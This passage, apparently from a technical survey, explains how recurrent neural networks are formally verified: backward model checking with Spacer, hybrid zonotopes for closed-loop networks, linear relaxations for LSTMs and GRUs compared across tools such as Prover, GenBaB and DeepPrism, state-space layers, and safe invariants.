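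Spacer, the model checker that Zhang and colleagues tried, works backwards from the forbidden states. Its basic operation finds states from which some allowed input leads to a violation, by eliminating the input and the next state from the formula. For example, let h_t = ReLU(h_(t−1) + x_t) with inputs in [−1, 1], and forbid h ≥ 5. An allowed input can make h + x ≥ 5 exactly when h ≥ 4, so those are the states one step before a violation. Two steps before, the condition is h ≥ 3, and five steps before, it is h ≥ 0, which includes the starting state h_0 = 0. The network is therefore unsafe, and the input x = 1 at each of five steps produces a violation.

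With several neurons, the states that lead to a violation form many polytopes. Spacer propagates only part of this set backwards at a time. Each part is an under-approximation, so any chain that reaches the starting state is a real violation. When a chain cannot continue, Spacer uses the transition relation to generalize from the failure and exclude more states at once. The same approach can produce proofs for unlimited horizons.

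Spacer's exact arithmetic makes long horizons slow because the numbers gain digits as the horizon grows. A weight in the common 32-bit format has up to 24 significant binary digits, so an exact product of 100 such weights can have 2,400. This growth was the main reason Spacer needed more than 20 hours for variants of the property about consistent evidence. By comparison, Zhang and colleagues limited the other methods to 100 minutes for each evidence range. They suggest adapting Spacer's techniques to floating-point arithmetic.

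## Hybrid zonotopes for networks that feed on their own output

When a recurrent network models a controlled machine, its output is the machine's next state, which the network reads as its next input. A small example is

h_t = ReLU(0.5 h_(t−1) + x_t − 0.5)

x_(t+1) = ReLU(1 − h_t)

with h_0 = 0 and x_1 in [0, 1]. After the first step, h_1 lies in [0, 0.5] and x_2 = 1 − h_1 lies in [0.5, 1]. A Minkowski sum would pair h_1 = 0.5 with x_2 = 1, although h_1 = 0.5 only ever occurs with x_2 = 0.5. It would put h_2 in [0, 0.75] and x_3 in [0.25, 1]. In fact 0.5 h_1 + x_2 equals 1 − 0.5 h_1, so h_2 lies in [0.25, 0.5] and x_3 in [0.5, 0.75]. If values of x_3 above 0.8 are forbidden, the impossible pairs are all that prevents a proof.

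Feed-forward controllers cause the same difficulty. Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes*, study a linear system whose next state is Ax + Bπ(x), where π is the controller. Both terms depend on x, so adding their sets of possible values over-approximates the set of next states. A tool can also lose the dependence when it converts one kind of set into another. *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems* (2021) criticizes an earlier version of NNV for this, because it used zonotopes for the controlled system and stars for the network.

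### Sets with two-valued variables

A zonotope is a centre plus a combination of vectors, called generators, whose coefficients all lie between −1 and 1. A constrained zonotope also requires the coefficients to satisfy linear equations, which allows it to describe any polytope. Bird, Pangborn and colleagues (2021), in *Hybrid zonotopes*, added variables that can only be −1 or 1. A hybrid zonotope contains all points

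c + G a + G′ s, where A a + A′ s = d

Each entry of a lies in [−1, 1] and each entry of s is −1 or 1. Fixing s gives a constrained zonotope, so a single hybrid zonotope with N two-valued variables can describe up to 2^N polytopes. Some choices of s may have no solution. In one example by Bird and colleagues, three two-valued variables give eight candidate pieces, one of which is empty.

Apart from s, this is close to a star set with equations instead of inequalities. Intersecting it with a half-space adds one equation and one continuous variable for the slack in the inequality.

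The compact description postpones the combinatorial work. Checking whether a hybrid zonotope is empty requires solving a MILP, and the solver may have to search many choices of s. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024), which describes a verification tool that supports hybrid zonotopes, reports that they currently scale only to small networks for this reason.

### The exact graph of a ReLU

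The graph of an unstable ReLU consists of two line segments. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, write their union with four continuous variables and one two-valued variable. For neuron 1 of the two-neuron example, with l = −0.19 and u = 0.26, their formula gives

z = 0.13 − 0.095 a_1 − 0.13 a_2 − 0.095 s

y = 0.13 − 0.13 a_2

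a_1 + a_3 + s = 1

a_2 + a_4 − s = 1

If s = 1, the last equation forces a_2 = a_4 = 1. Then y = 0 and z = −0.095(1 + a_1), which covers the inactive range from −0.19 to 0. If s = −1, the third line forces a_1 = a_3 = 1, so y = z, and both range from 0 to 0.26. The value of s determines which case applies, as δ does in the solver encoding.

One more equation sets z equal to the neuron's actual pre-activation. An unstable ReLU therefore adds 4 continuous variables, 1 two-valued variable and 3 equations. *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) gets the same counts with a slightly different construction.

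Both neurons in the two-neuron example are unstable, so the hybrid zonotope needs two binary variables. This single set describes the pentagon and two segments that the polytope and star methods list separately.

The 2022 method of Zhang and Xu was much less compact. At each unstable neuron, it formed the union of an active and an inactive copy of the whole set, which turned N binary variables into 2N + 1. A set that started with no binary variables would have 511 after nine unstable ReLUs, compared with nine under the newer construction.

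(The counts leave out stable ReLUs. Taken literally, the 2026 formula for a layer's graph also gives each stable neuron one continuous variable and one equation. An implementation can avoid both by passing an active neuron's value straight on and setting an inactive one to zero.)

### The constrained product

In the small closed-loop example, let x_1 = 0.5 + 0.5 a_0. The first ReLU is unstable on [−0.5, 0.5], and its exact graph gives

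h_1 = 0.25 − 0.25 a_2

x_2 = 0.75 + 0.25 a_2

Both expressions use the same a_2. In their 2026 paper on recurrent networks, Zhang and Xu preserve this link with an operation they call the constrained product. It applies to two hybrid zonotopes when the second's equations begin with all of the first's, over the same variables. It stacks the two expressions into one vector and keeps a single copy of the variables and equations. Here it gives the segment of pairs from (0, 1) to (0.5, 0.5), whereas the ordinary product of the two sets is a square.

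To keep the equations in the required order, Zhang and Xu always put new variables at the end of the list and new equations below the old ones. The constrained product is valid only if the shared variables also stand for the same quantities. For example, two independent inputs in [0, 1] can both be written as 0.5 + 0.5a with no equations, so they meet the ordering condition trivially. Their constrained product would contain only the pairs in which the inputs are equal, and a safety proof based on it would miss almost every allowed pair. In a closed-loop network, the shared variables do stand for the same quantities because every set comes from the same initial state.

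At each step, the algorithm goes through the layers in order:

1. Pair the layer's previous hidden state with the current output of the layer below, using the constrained product.
2. Apply the weights and bias to get the pre-activations.
3. Bound each pre-activation and attach the exact ReLU graphs.
4. Keep the neurons' outputs as the new hidden state.

For step 3, Zhang and Xu use CROWN, a fast method that propagates linear bounds through the network. Computing the tightest bounds would require solving two MILPs per neuron. Loose bounds don't make the set larger, because the linking equation restricts each graph to pre-activations that occur. Loose bounds can only make a stable ReLU look unstable, which adds unnecessary variables.

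### Forward and backward sets from one intersection

Once the algorithm has the state at step t, another constrained product pairs it with the first state. Zhang and Xu call the result the state-pair set:

S_t = {(x_1, x_t) : the network starts at x_1 and reaches x_t}

In the example, the pair (x_1, x_3) is (0.5 + 0.5 a_0, 0.625 − 0.125 a_2). Only one ReLU is unstable over these two steps, so describing the set takes five continuous variables, one two-valued variable and three equations. The set consists of two line segments, one from (0, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.5) and the other from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0.75).

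One intersection now answers questions in either direction. To find the forward reachable set, the verifier restricts x_1 to the starting states of interest and reads off x_t. To find the backward reachable set, meaning the starting states that lead into a target set, it restricts x_t to the target and reads off x_1. For example:

- Starting states in [0.6, 0.8] lead to x_3 in [0.55, 0.65].
- The target x_3 ≥ 0.6 has the backward set [0.7, 1].
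- The single target value x_3 = 0.5 has the backward set [0, 0.5], because the first ReLU sends all these starting states to the same hidden state.

The pairs have to start from the first state because x_t alone does not determine x_(t+1). If x_1 = 0.75, the network outputs x_2 = 0.75 and then x_3 = 0.625. The input is 0.75 both times, but the outputs differ because the hidden state has changed from 0 to 0.25. The 2023 method for feed-forward controllers could work backwards one step at a time because each state determined the next. In a recurrent network, a backward step would also have to include the hidden state.

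Zhang and Xu generally prefer forward analysis for safety proofs because it can start from the small set of initial states. Backward analysis needs a state-pair set over a larger domain, where more ReLUs are unstable. In the example, the first ReLU is unstable over [0, 1] but always active over [0.6, 0.8]. If the proof fails, the backward set shows which initial states cause the failure.

An over-approximated backward set of an unsafe target still proves safety at that step if it contains no initial state. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023) compute these over-approximations for non-linear machines and other activation functions in *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems*. Proving that a controller can reach a goal requires an under-approximation, which contains only states from which the system can reach the goal. Zhang, Winn and colleagues (2025) compute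 these in *Goal-Reaching Control Synthesis for Neural Network Control Systems via Backward Reachability*.

### Whether this avoids unrolling

Zhang and Xu state that their method does not unroll the network into a long feed-forward one. It creates each hidden state only once, which makes it more efficient than the 2019 encoding for closed loops.

But the variables still accumulate. If N_t is the total number of unstable ReLUs up to the state at step t, the state-pair set has

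4N_t continuous variables, N_t two-valued variables and 3N_t equations

on top of those that describe the starting states. A neuron that is unstable at ten steps adds ten groups of variables. Reading off x_t doesn't remove the earlier groups, because the equations still connect x_t to them. The final MILP has one two-valued variable for each unstable ReLU at each step, as an unrolled encoding does once it has dropped the stable ones.

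The method is therefore closer to the recursive solver encoding of Hosseini and Lomuscio than the contrast with unrolling suggests. Its practical advantage is that a verifier can build the state-pair set once for a domain and then intersect it with different starting sets, targets or unsafe regions. The difficulty of each query still depends on N_t, which tends to grow with the horizon.

### Choosing which ReLUs stay exact

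To limit the number of two-valued variables, Zhang and Xu replace some exact ReLU graphs with the triangle relaxation. In the formulas for neuron 1, this only means letting s take any value between −1 and 1. The five variables then describe exactly the triangle. Because s changes from a two-valued variable to a continuous one, the number of variables and equations stays the same.

The user sets a limit N_b on the number of ReLUs that stay exact. The algorithm first bounds all pre-activations at all steps and then ranks the unstable ReLUs by the area of their triangles,

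−lu/2

The N_b ReLUs with the largest areas stay exact. If N_b = 0, the set is convex and a linear program can answer each query, and if N_b is at least N_t, the set is exact. Zhang and Xu prove that, with the bounds fixed, raising N_b never makes the computed set larger. They illustrate this with five values of N_b on a network of ten hidden neurons.

In the two-neuron example, the areas are 0.19 × 0.26/2 = 0.0247 for neuron 1 and 0.05 × 0.26/2 = 0.0065 for neuron 2. With N_b = 1, neuron 1 keeps its two-valued variable.

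This happens to be the worse choice for the property used earlier, that the new h_1 + h_2 stays below 0.3:

| ReLUs kept exact | Largest computed h_1 + h_2 |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.329 |
| neuron 1 | 0.312 |
| neuron 2 | 0.297 |
| both | 0.28 |

Keeping neuron 2 exact would prove the property, but the ranking selects neuron 1. With both neurons relaxed, the maximum occurs at z_1 = 0.22 and z_2 = 0.06, where the relaxation overstates neuron 1's output by 0.017 and neuron 2's by 0.032, even though neuron 2 has the smaller triangle. A triangle's area measures the looseness over the whole range of z, but a proof depends on the looseness near the states that could violate the property. Zhang and Xu note that their method can use other rankings, including two from branch-and-bound verifiers.

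The ranking also does not account for the step at which a ReLU occurs. A relaxation error at the first step can affect every later state, but if the bounds widen over time, the late ReLUs have the largest triangles and take up most of the limit.

Ranking all steps together gives more direct control than the group's earlier approach. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2024), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems With Tunable Accuracy and Efficiency*, went layer by layer and relaxed a ReLU if the smaller of |l| and u was at most γ times the larger. In the two-neuron example the ratios are 0.73 and 0.19, so γ = 0.5 would relax only neuron 2. However, the ratio does not depend on the size of the bounds. A ReLU with bounds of −0.001 and 0.001 has a ratio of 1, so it stays exact for every γ below 1, although relaxing it would hardly change the set. The choice of γ also does not directly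 fix the number of two-valued variables.

Relaxing every ReLU to its tightest triangle doesn't generally give the convex hull of the network's outputs, because the relaxations ignore some interactions between neurons. *Sharp Hybrid Zonotopes* (2025) studies descriptions whose relaxation is the convex hull. For a region defined by a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons, the relaxed description has 2,047 continuous variables and 1,792 equations. With the usual relaxation, the network's 20 ReLUs would add at most 100 variables and 60 equations.

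### The two-cart experiment

In a paper accepted by the American Control Conference, Zhang and Xu tested the method on two carts connected by springs and dampers. One recurrent network with 4 hidden units imitates the carts, and another with 8 imitates their controller. Together they form a closed-loop network with two recurrent layers. The state consists of each cart's position and velocity, and each time step lasts 0.1 seconds.

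From a box of initial states, they computed the forward sets up to step 5:

| Step | Unstable ReLUs so far |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 9 |

At step 5, the exact set needs 36 continuous variables, 9 two-valued variables and 27 equations beyond those for the initial box. The four transitions involve 48 hidden ReLUs, so most are stable. Zhang and Xu compared exact sets, with a limit of nine, to over-approximations with a limit of two. In plots of the two positions, each exact set lies inside its over-approximation, as the theory predicts.

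The experiment is a small demonstration. It covers 0.4 seconds of motion, and the paper gives no running times, so it doesn't show how quickly the MILPs become harder. The sets also describe the two trained networks, and a proof about the physical carts would have to account for the networks' errors. (The paper's formulas put a ReLU on every output, but the unsafe region in the experiment requires a negative velocity, which such an output could never produce. The experiment must have used another output function or shifted the states.)

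For the backward analysis, Zhang and Xu chose a small unsafe region and computed the initial states that reach it at step 5. They then propagated these states forwards and took the product of the sets at steps 1 to 5, which they call the unsafe sequence set. It contains every unsafe trajectory, but also sequences that no trajectory follows.

In the one-neuron closed-loop example, if x_3 ≥ 0.6 is unsafe, the unsafe initial states are [0.7, 1]. They lead to x_2 in [0.5, 0.8] and x_3 in [0.6, 0.75]. The product of these intervals includes (0.7, 0.5, 0.75), which the network cannot produce, because starting from 0.7 it produces 0.8 and then 0.6. The true set of unsafe sequences is a line segment from (0.7, 0.8, 0.6) to (1, 0.5, 0.75).

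Earlier in the paper, Zhang and Xu correctly define the unsafe sequences by requiring each state to follow from the first. A hybrid zonotope can represent the set of these sequences if the verifier stacks all five states over their shared variables. The verifier can instead pick any initial state from the exact backward set and run the network forwards to get a genuine counterexample.

### Adding inputs from outside

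Zhang and Xu use these sets for closed-loop networks, but the sets can also handle the phases of a task such as random-dot motion. The derivation below is based on the definitions above and is not a published algorithm.

Suppose h_(t−1) = c + G a + G′ s, with its equations, and the new input is independent of the past. Write the input as x_t = p + Q r, where r is a new list of variables between −1 and 1. The pre-activation is then

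z_t = (W_h c + W_x p + b) + W_h G a + W_h G′ s + W_x Q r

The existing equations are unchanged and do not contain r. This operation is the Minkowski sum that Bird and colleagues define for hybrid zonotopes, and it is exact here because the input is independent. The ReLU graphs then follow as before.

The random-dot network has 50 varying inputs and at most 700 unstable ReLUs, so describing its final hidden state takes up to 2,850 continuous variables, 700 binary variables and 2,100 equations.

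Joint constraints fit in as well. A minimum average over the stimulus phase is one half-space, which adds one equation and one continuous variable. For a single opposing spike, suppose ordinary evidence lies in [0.36, 0.72] and the spike in [−0.72, −0.36]. The evidence at each stimulus step is then

e_t = 0.18 r_t − 0.54 q_t

where q_t is 1 for a spike and −1 otherwise. As in the solver encoding, one equation limits the phase to a single spike, here q_11 + … + q_60 = −48.

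The constrained product works for stacked layers in a closed loop because each new input includes all earlier equations, even those of the upper layers. An outside input includes none of them, so the first layer's new state lacks the equations that determine the second layer's previous state, and the constrained product no longer applies. The verifier can instead keep one list of variables and equations for the whole network and express every state using that list.

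Pairing each whole input sequence with its output at step t then gives a counterpart of the state-pair set. Intersecting this set with the forbidden outputs leaves exactly the input sequences that violate the property at that step.

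## Linear bounds for LSTM and GRU networks

The exact methods described so far depend on the ReLU being linear on each side of zero. LSTM and GRU networks instead multiply the outputs of smooth functions at every step. Verifiers enclose these products between linear bounds, and most of the research is about making the bounds tight.

An LSTM carries two vectors from step to step, h_t and the cell state c_t, which together make up its hidden state. With σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which lies between 0 and 1, one step is

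i_t = σ(W_ix x_t + W_ih h_(t−1) + b_i)

f_t = σ(W_fx x_t + W_fh h_(t−1) + b_f)

g_t = tanh(W_gx x_t + W_gh h_(t−1) + b_g)

q_t = σ(W_qx x_t + W_qh h_(t−1) + b_q)

c_t = f_t ⊙ c_(t−1) + i_t ⊙ g_t

h_t = q_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

The symbol ⊙ denotes entrywise multiplication. The forget gate f_t scales the old cell state, the input gate i_t scales the new candidate g_t, and the output gate q_t scales the result. A GRU carries only h_t, which it updates by h_t = (1 − p_t) ⊙ n_t + p_t ⊙ h_(t−1), where p_t is a gate and n_t is a candidate between −1 and 1.

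Splitting a sigmoid at any point leaves two curved pieces. The products in LSTM and GRU updates would be nonlinear even if the activations were linear, because multiplying two linear functions gives a quadratic one. The reachable set therefore has curved sides in general, and no finite union of polytopes describes it exactly.

### Substituting backwards through time

In *POPQORN*, Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019) gave what they believe were the first guaranteed robustness bounds for recurrent networks, including LSTMs and GRUs. Their method encloses each non-linear operation between two linear functions of the quantities that enter it. To find an upper bound on an output, it then works backwards:

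1. Write the output as a linear function of h_T, the vector at the last step.
2. Replace each entry of h_T by its upper linear function if its coefficient is positive, and by its lower one if the coefficient is negative.
3. Do the same for the cell state, and replace the pre-activations by their definitions. The expression now contains x_T, h_(T−1) and c_(T−1).
4. Leave the x_T term in place and repeat for the earlier steps.

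With the starting state known, the result has the form

output ≤ w_1·x_1 + w_2·x_2 + … + w_T·x_T + constant

Each term now depends on the input at a single step, so the verifier maximizes w_t·x_t over that step's set X_t and adds up the results. A fixed input contributes a constant term. Ko and colleagues use separate input sets for each step to perturb one word of a question, or one pen movement of a handwritten digit, and leave the rest of the sequence unchanged.

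The verifier can also use the linear form with a joint constraint, by maximizing the whole sum over the allowed sequences with one linear program. Suppose h_1 = tanh(x_1) and the next pre-activation is z_2 = x_2 − h_1, with both inputs in [0, 1]. On this range tanh(x_1) ≤ x_1, so z_2 ≥ x_2 − x_1. If a joint constraint requires x_2 ≥ x_1, this bound proves that z_2 is never negative.

Without the joint constraint, the same line gives only z_2 ≥ −1, although the true minimum is −0.762, which interval arithmetic would find immediately. The tangent to tanh at x_1 = 1 also gives this minimum, since its bound, z_2 ≥ x_2 − 0.42 x_1 − 0.342, is at least −0.762 over the box. But under the joint constraint, the tangent gives only z_2 ≥ −0.342. The best line depends on which inputs the constraint allows, so no fixed rule for choosing the line is always best.

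Linear bounds are usually tighter than intervals when several terms share a quantity. For example, if a GRU neuron's candidate and old state both equal 1 and its gate has value p, the new state is (1 − p) + p = 1 for any p. When the gate's pre-activation lies in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic gives each term an upper bound of 0.731, so its upper bound on the new state is 1.46. Linear bounds on the two terms, written in the shared pre-activation, have slopes that cancel when added, which gives an upper bound of about 1.01.

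The linear functions are valid only over a known range of pre-activations and cell states. The verifier computes these ranges by running the same backward procedure for the earlier neurons, one time step after another. Each step goes back further than the last, so the computation grows roughly with the square of the horizon.

### A bound on one gated product

Consider one entry of q_t ⊙ tanh(c_t). Let x be the output gate's pre-activation, in [−1, 1], and y the cell state, in [0, 1]. Since tanh(y) is never negative here, the product is smallest when the gate is smallest and largest when the gate is largest:

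0.269 tanh(y) ≤ σ(x) tanh(y) ≤ 0.731 tanh(y)

Both sides are still curved in y. Between 0 and 1 the graph of tanh bends downwards, so it lies above the straight line that joins its endpoints, 0.762y, and below its tangent at zero, which is y. With the constants rounded outwards to keep the inequalities true,

0.204 y ≤ σ(x) tanh(y) ≤ 0.732 y

This upper bound ignores x. A plane that rises with both variables, 0.14(x + 1) + 0.28y, is also a valid upper bound. At some sample points the values are:

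| x | y | σ(x) tanh(y) | 0.204y | 0.732y | 0.14(x + 1) + 0.28y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0.205 | 0.204 | 0.732 | 0.280 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.231 | 0.102 | 0.366 | 0.280 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.280 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.338 | 0.102 | 0.366 | 0.420 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.557 | 0.204 | 0.732 | 0.560 |

The average of a linear function over a rectangle is its value at the centre, so the second row shows that the tilted plane is tighter on average. But it is looser at (1, 0) and (1, 0.5). If the states that might violate the property have an open gate and a small cell state, 0.732y is the better bound.

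### The early tools: POPQORN, Cert-RNN and Prover

Ko and colleagues use gradient descent to look for planes like the tilted one, separately for each product in the network. To measure robustness, they search for the largest perturbation at which the lower bound on the correct class's score is at least the upper bound on every other class's score. Later verifiers bound the difference between the scores directly, which is tighter because shared terms can cancel.

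Computing the bounds was slow. On a server with 16 GPUs, 1,000 samples took about four hours for LSTMs that read 4 inputs and a day for LSTMs that read 14.

In *Cert-RNN*, Du, Ji and colleagues (2021) improved the planes themselves, using tangents to bound the sigmoid and tanh more precisely and deriving the bounds on products case by case. Ryou and colleagues' verifier, Prover, instead fits each plane by linear programming. It samples points on the surface and finds the plane that stays on the correct side of every sampled point, with the smallest total vertical distance to the points.

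A plane that is valid at the sampled points may still cut through the surface between them, so Prover checks for violations and shifts the plane if necessary. The largest violation must occur on the edge of the rectangle or at a point where the surface and the plane have the same slopes, so checking these places is enough.

Prover also changed how the verifier chooses planes. For each product, it computes several valid planes and takes a weighted average, which is also valid. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to improve the final bound that the proof needs, rather than the fit at each product. With these methods, Ryou and colleagues verified speech classifiers, including the non-linear preprocessing that turns sound into network inputs.

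### Optimized bounds and branching in GenBaB

Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) extended both adjustable bounds and splitting in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*. Their method, GenBaB, is part of the verifier α,β-CROWN, which propagates linear bounds backwards as described above.

For a product st, with s and t in known ranges, there are two upper planes with the same average height. In the example, with s = σ(x) and t = tanh(y), they are

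0.731 t and 0.762 s + 0.269 t − 0.205

The two upper planes are equally tight on average, so Shi and colleagues mix them in proportions α and 1 − α and optimize α for the final bound. They do the same for the lower planes.

If the optimized bounds still do not prove the property, GenBaB splits a neuron's range in two and bounds each part separately. For a ReLU the only sensible splitting point is zero, but for a smooth curve or a product the best point varies. Shi and colleagues calculate good splitting points in advance for many ranges and store them in a table. This calculation is done once per network and took 761 seconds for an LSTM.

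Splitting one neuron's range in an LSTM can tighten the bounds on several operations. For example, the cell state c_t is an input to both the tanh at step t and the multiplication by the forget gate at step t+1, so splitting its range tightens the bounds on both. To choose which neuron to split, GenBaB estimates the final bound that would result from splitting each candidate. It saves time by reusing stored linear bounds that express the candidate directly in terms of the inputs.

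Splitting never makes a product exact, but it does shrink the error. At the centre of the two ranges, the best planes miss the product by

(width of s) × (width of t) / 4

or about 0.088 in the example. Halving one range halves this error, and halving both leaves a quarter. A property that holds with a margin to spare could therefore be proved in principle by splitting often enough, though the number of cases may be enormous.

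In the experiments, Shi and colleagues allowed 300 seconds per image and cut each image into a short sequence of parts. The table gives the number of images proved robust:

| Images and LSTM | Prover | Optimized bounds | With branching | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 7 steps, 32 neurons | 63 | 82 | 84 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 steps, 32 neurons | 8 | 16 | 20 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 steps, 64 neurons | 3 | 9 | 14 | 100 |

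The upper limit is the number of images for which an attack found no counterexample. The perturbation was 0.01 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 1/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs. The CIFAR-10 rows exclude images that a basic version of CROWN could already verify, so their results are not success rates over ordinary test images.

On the MNIST network, α,β-CROWN verified many more images than Prover even without branching, and branching added only two more. Branching helped far more on a feed-forward network with sine activations, where it raised the number verified from 4 to 60. The LSTM may have gained less because GenBaB doesn't recompute the ranges of other neurons after a split, so splitting a gate at an early step leaves the planes at the many later steps as loose as before.

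### Fitting both planes together in DeepPrism

*Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents a verifier called DeepPrism. Over a rectangle of values for x and y, the upper and lower planes enclose a solid with four vertical sides. DeepPrism chooses the planes to keep both the volume and the surface area of this solid small.

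The volume between the planes is the area of the rectangle times the distance between the planes at its centre. In the example above, the rectangle has area 2. With the lower plane 0.204y, the volume is 0.53 for the upper plane 0.732y and 0.36 for the tilted one. The surface area is not linear in the planes' coefficients, so the linear program uses a measure of their tilt instead. It gives the central distance a weight of 0.674 and the tilt a weight of 0.326.

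The real change Lin and colleagues make to Prover is the penalty on tilt. Solving for the two planes together gives the same planes as solving separately, because the constraints on the upper plane do not involve the lower one and the objective is a sum of one part for each plane. This undercuts their argument that Prover loses accuracy by fitting the planes independently. Their volume criterion differs from Prover's criterion only through Prover's sampling, as they partly acknowledge, since Prover's vertical distances, averaged over the whole rectangle, add up to the central distance between the planes.

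(The paper describes this penalty in two ways. The introduction uses the gap between the highest point of the upper plane and the lowest point of the lower one, while the printed formula adds up the deviations at all eight corners. With the published weights, the formula would replace the lower plane 0.204y by the constant 0, while the version in the introduction would keep it. Anyone reimplementing the method should check the code.)

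The experiments cover MNIST, two speech datasets (Google Speech Commands and the Free Spoken Digit Dataset) and Rotten Tomatoes film reviews. The baselines are Prover and RNN-Guard, a 2023 tool. With one pair of planes per product and a perturbation of 0.012, the percentages certified on MNIST were:

| Steps | Hidden neurons | Layers | RNN-Guard | Prover | DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 40 | 45 | 83 |
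| 4 | 32 | 2 | 25 | 49 | 68 |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 20 | 25 | 59 |
| 4 | 64 | 1 | 53 | 81 | 88 |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 62 | 86 | 93 |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 7 | 14 | 53 |

DeepPrism's advantage was much smaller on the other datasets. On Google Speech Commands, it certified 46% at the smallest perturbation, compared with 44% for Prover and 20% for RNN-Guard. At the third-smallest perturbation, DeepPrism and Prover both certified 14%. On spoken digits, DeepPrism was never more than three points ahead of Prover. On film reviews, DeepPrism certified 84% and Prover 77% at the smallest perturbation, and at the largest DeepPrism certified 2% and Prover none.

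DeepPrism can also divide the rectangle into parts, fit a pair of planes to each, and mix the planes with optimized weights, as Prover does. Each plane must be valid over the whole rectangle for the mixture to be sound. On a two-layer MNIST network with a perturbation of 0.02, DeepPrism certified 54% with four rectangular parts and 64% with sixteen, which took nearly twice as long. Lin and colleagues found little difference between the two tools when both mixed several planes. Optimizing for the final bound apparently makes up for most of a single plane's weaknesses.

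Lin and colleagues call Prover the state of the art, but they did not compare DeepPrism with GenBaB, which had already certified more images than Prover on all three LSTMs above. The published figures are not enough to rank DeepPrism against GenBaB. GenBaB's 84 images and DeepPrism's 53% both come from LSTMs with 7 steps and 32 neurons, but the networks and perturbations differ, and DeepPrism's figure is for single planes.

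### How the error grows with sequence length

Errors carry over from step to step, as in ReLU networks. In LSTM and GRU networks, they also widen the ranges over which the next planes must hold, which makes those planes looser.

The forget gate determines how long an error in the cell state lasts. If the gate is always 0.9, about 12% of an error remains after 20 steps, but at 0.99 about 82% remains. An LSTM that has learned to retain information over a long sequence therefore also retains the verifier's errors.

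The POPQORN experiments show how much precision this can cost. Ko and colleagues trained LSTMs with 32 neurons on MNIST images cut into 4, 7 or 14 slices. They compared the largest perturbation the method could certify with the smallest at which an attack succeeded, taking averages over the test samples:

| Steps | Certified | Successful attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0202 | 0.2546 | 13 |
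| 7 | 0.0165 | 0.2635 | 16 |
| 14 | 0.0099 | 0.3148 | 32 |

The true limit lies between the two values. The certified perturbation halved, but the networks for longer sequences were no easier to attack, which suggests that the bounds became looser rather than that the networks became less robust. The comparison is imperfect because each length has its own network and a stronger attack might succeed with a smaller perturbation. When perturbations were measured by Euclidean distance, the attacks needed smaller perturbations as sequences got longer, but the certified values fell much faster.

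Loose bounds can also distort conclusions about which inputs matter. When Ko and colleagues perturbed one pen movement at a time, later movements tended to have larger certified limits. They attribute this to the shape of the digit, since a movement shifts only the points after it. But a late input also passes through fewer relaxed gates before it reaches the output, so its bound would be tighter even if all movements mattered equally.

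Marzari and Marchesini (2026) abandon worst-case proofs for networks that control an agent over many steps because they consider the accumulated error too serious. In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, they instead sample histories under the trained controller, train a classifier to recognize hidden states that can occur, and estimate what share of these states lead to a violation, with a statistical bound on the error.

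Optimizing the planes helps most while the ranges are still moderate, because a tight plane then exists. Branching helps when a few gates cause most of the remaining error. After many steps with wide ranges, the error is spread over too many products for either method to remove it quickly.

### State-space layers

Some sequence models avoid the problem inside the recurrence by making it linear. A linear state-space layer computes

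h_t = A h_(t−1) + B x_t

with fixed matrices A and B. Repeated substitution gives the state directly as an affine function of the inputs:

h_t = A^t h_0 + A^(t−1) B x_1 + … + A B x_(t−1) + B x_t

The verifier can find the exact range of any linear function of h_t by maximizing one term per step, without splitting or relaxation. For example, suppose h_t = 0.9 h_(t−1) + x_t with h_0 = 0, and the input lies in [0, 1] for ten steps and is zero for the next twenty. The largest possible final state is 0.9^20 × (1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9^9), or about 0.79. If a joint constraint limits the average input over the first ten steps to 0.5, the maximum falls to about 0.50, which occurs when all the input comes in the last five of those steps.

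A complete model stacks several such linear recurrent layers with non-linear functions between them, and these functions still need relaxation or splitting. However, a signal passes through each function only once, however many time steps it spends in the linear recurrences. The number of successive relaxations therefore depends on the number of layers and not on the sequence length, whereas in an LSTM it grows with both.

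Products return when the coefficients depend on the input, as in selective models such as Mamba. The recurrence then has the form

h_t = a(x_t) ⊙ h_(t−1) + b(x_t)

and the first term is a gate times a state, like the forget gate's product in an LSTM. If a(x) = σ(x), x lies in [−1, 1] and the old state in [0, 1], the exact range of the new term is [0, 0.731], but its graph is curved and needs bounding planes. Over a phase of 50 varying inputs, the contribution of the first is multiplied by 49 later coefficients.

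Phases with a constant input remain easy for the first layer, because a(x_t) and b(x_t) are then fixed numbers and the step is affine again. In the response phase of the random-dot task, such a layer would add no relaxation error. An LSTM lacks this advantage because its gates also depend on h_(t−1), so they vary even when the input is constant. Higher layers of a selective model lack it too, because their inputs are the changing outputs of the layer below.

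## Invariants for long phases and unlimited horizons

If the input constraint stays the same throughout a long phase, a verifier can avoid step-by-step computation by finding an invariant, a set of hidden states that the network cannot leave while that constraint holds. The verifier then needs to check only one step to cover the whole phase, however long it lasts.

### Three conditions, all tied to the inputs

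Suppose a phase starts with hidden states in S, its inputs lie in X, and B contains the forbidden hidden states. Write F(H, X) for the states one step after H. A set I is a safe invariant if

1. S ⊆ I
2. F(I, X) ⊆ I
3. I ∩ B = ∅

The phase starts inside I, no step leads out of I, and I contains no forbidden states. By induction, the network is safe at every step of the phase.

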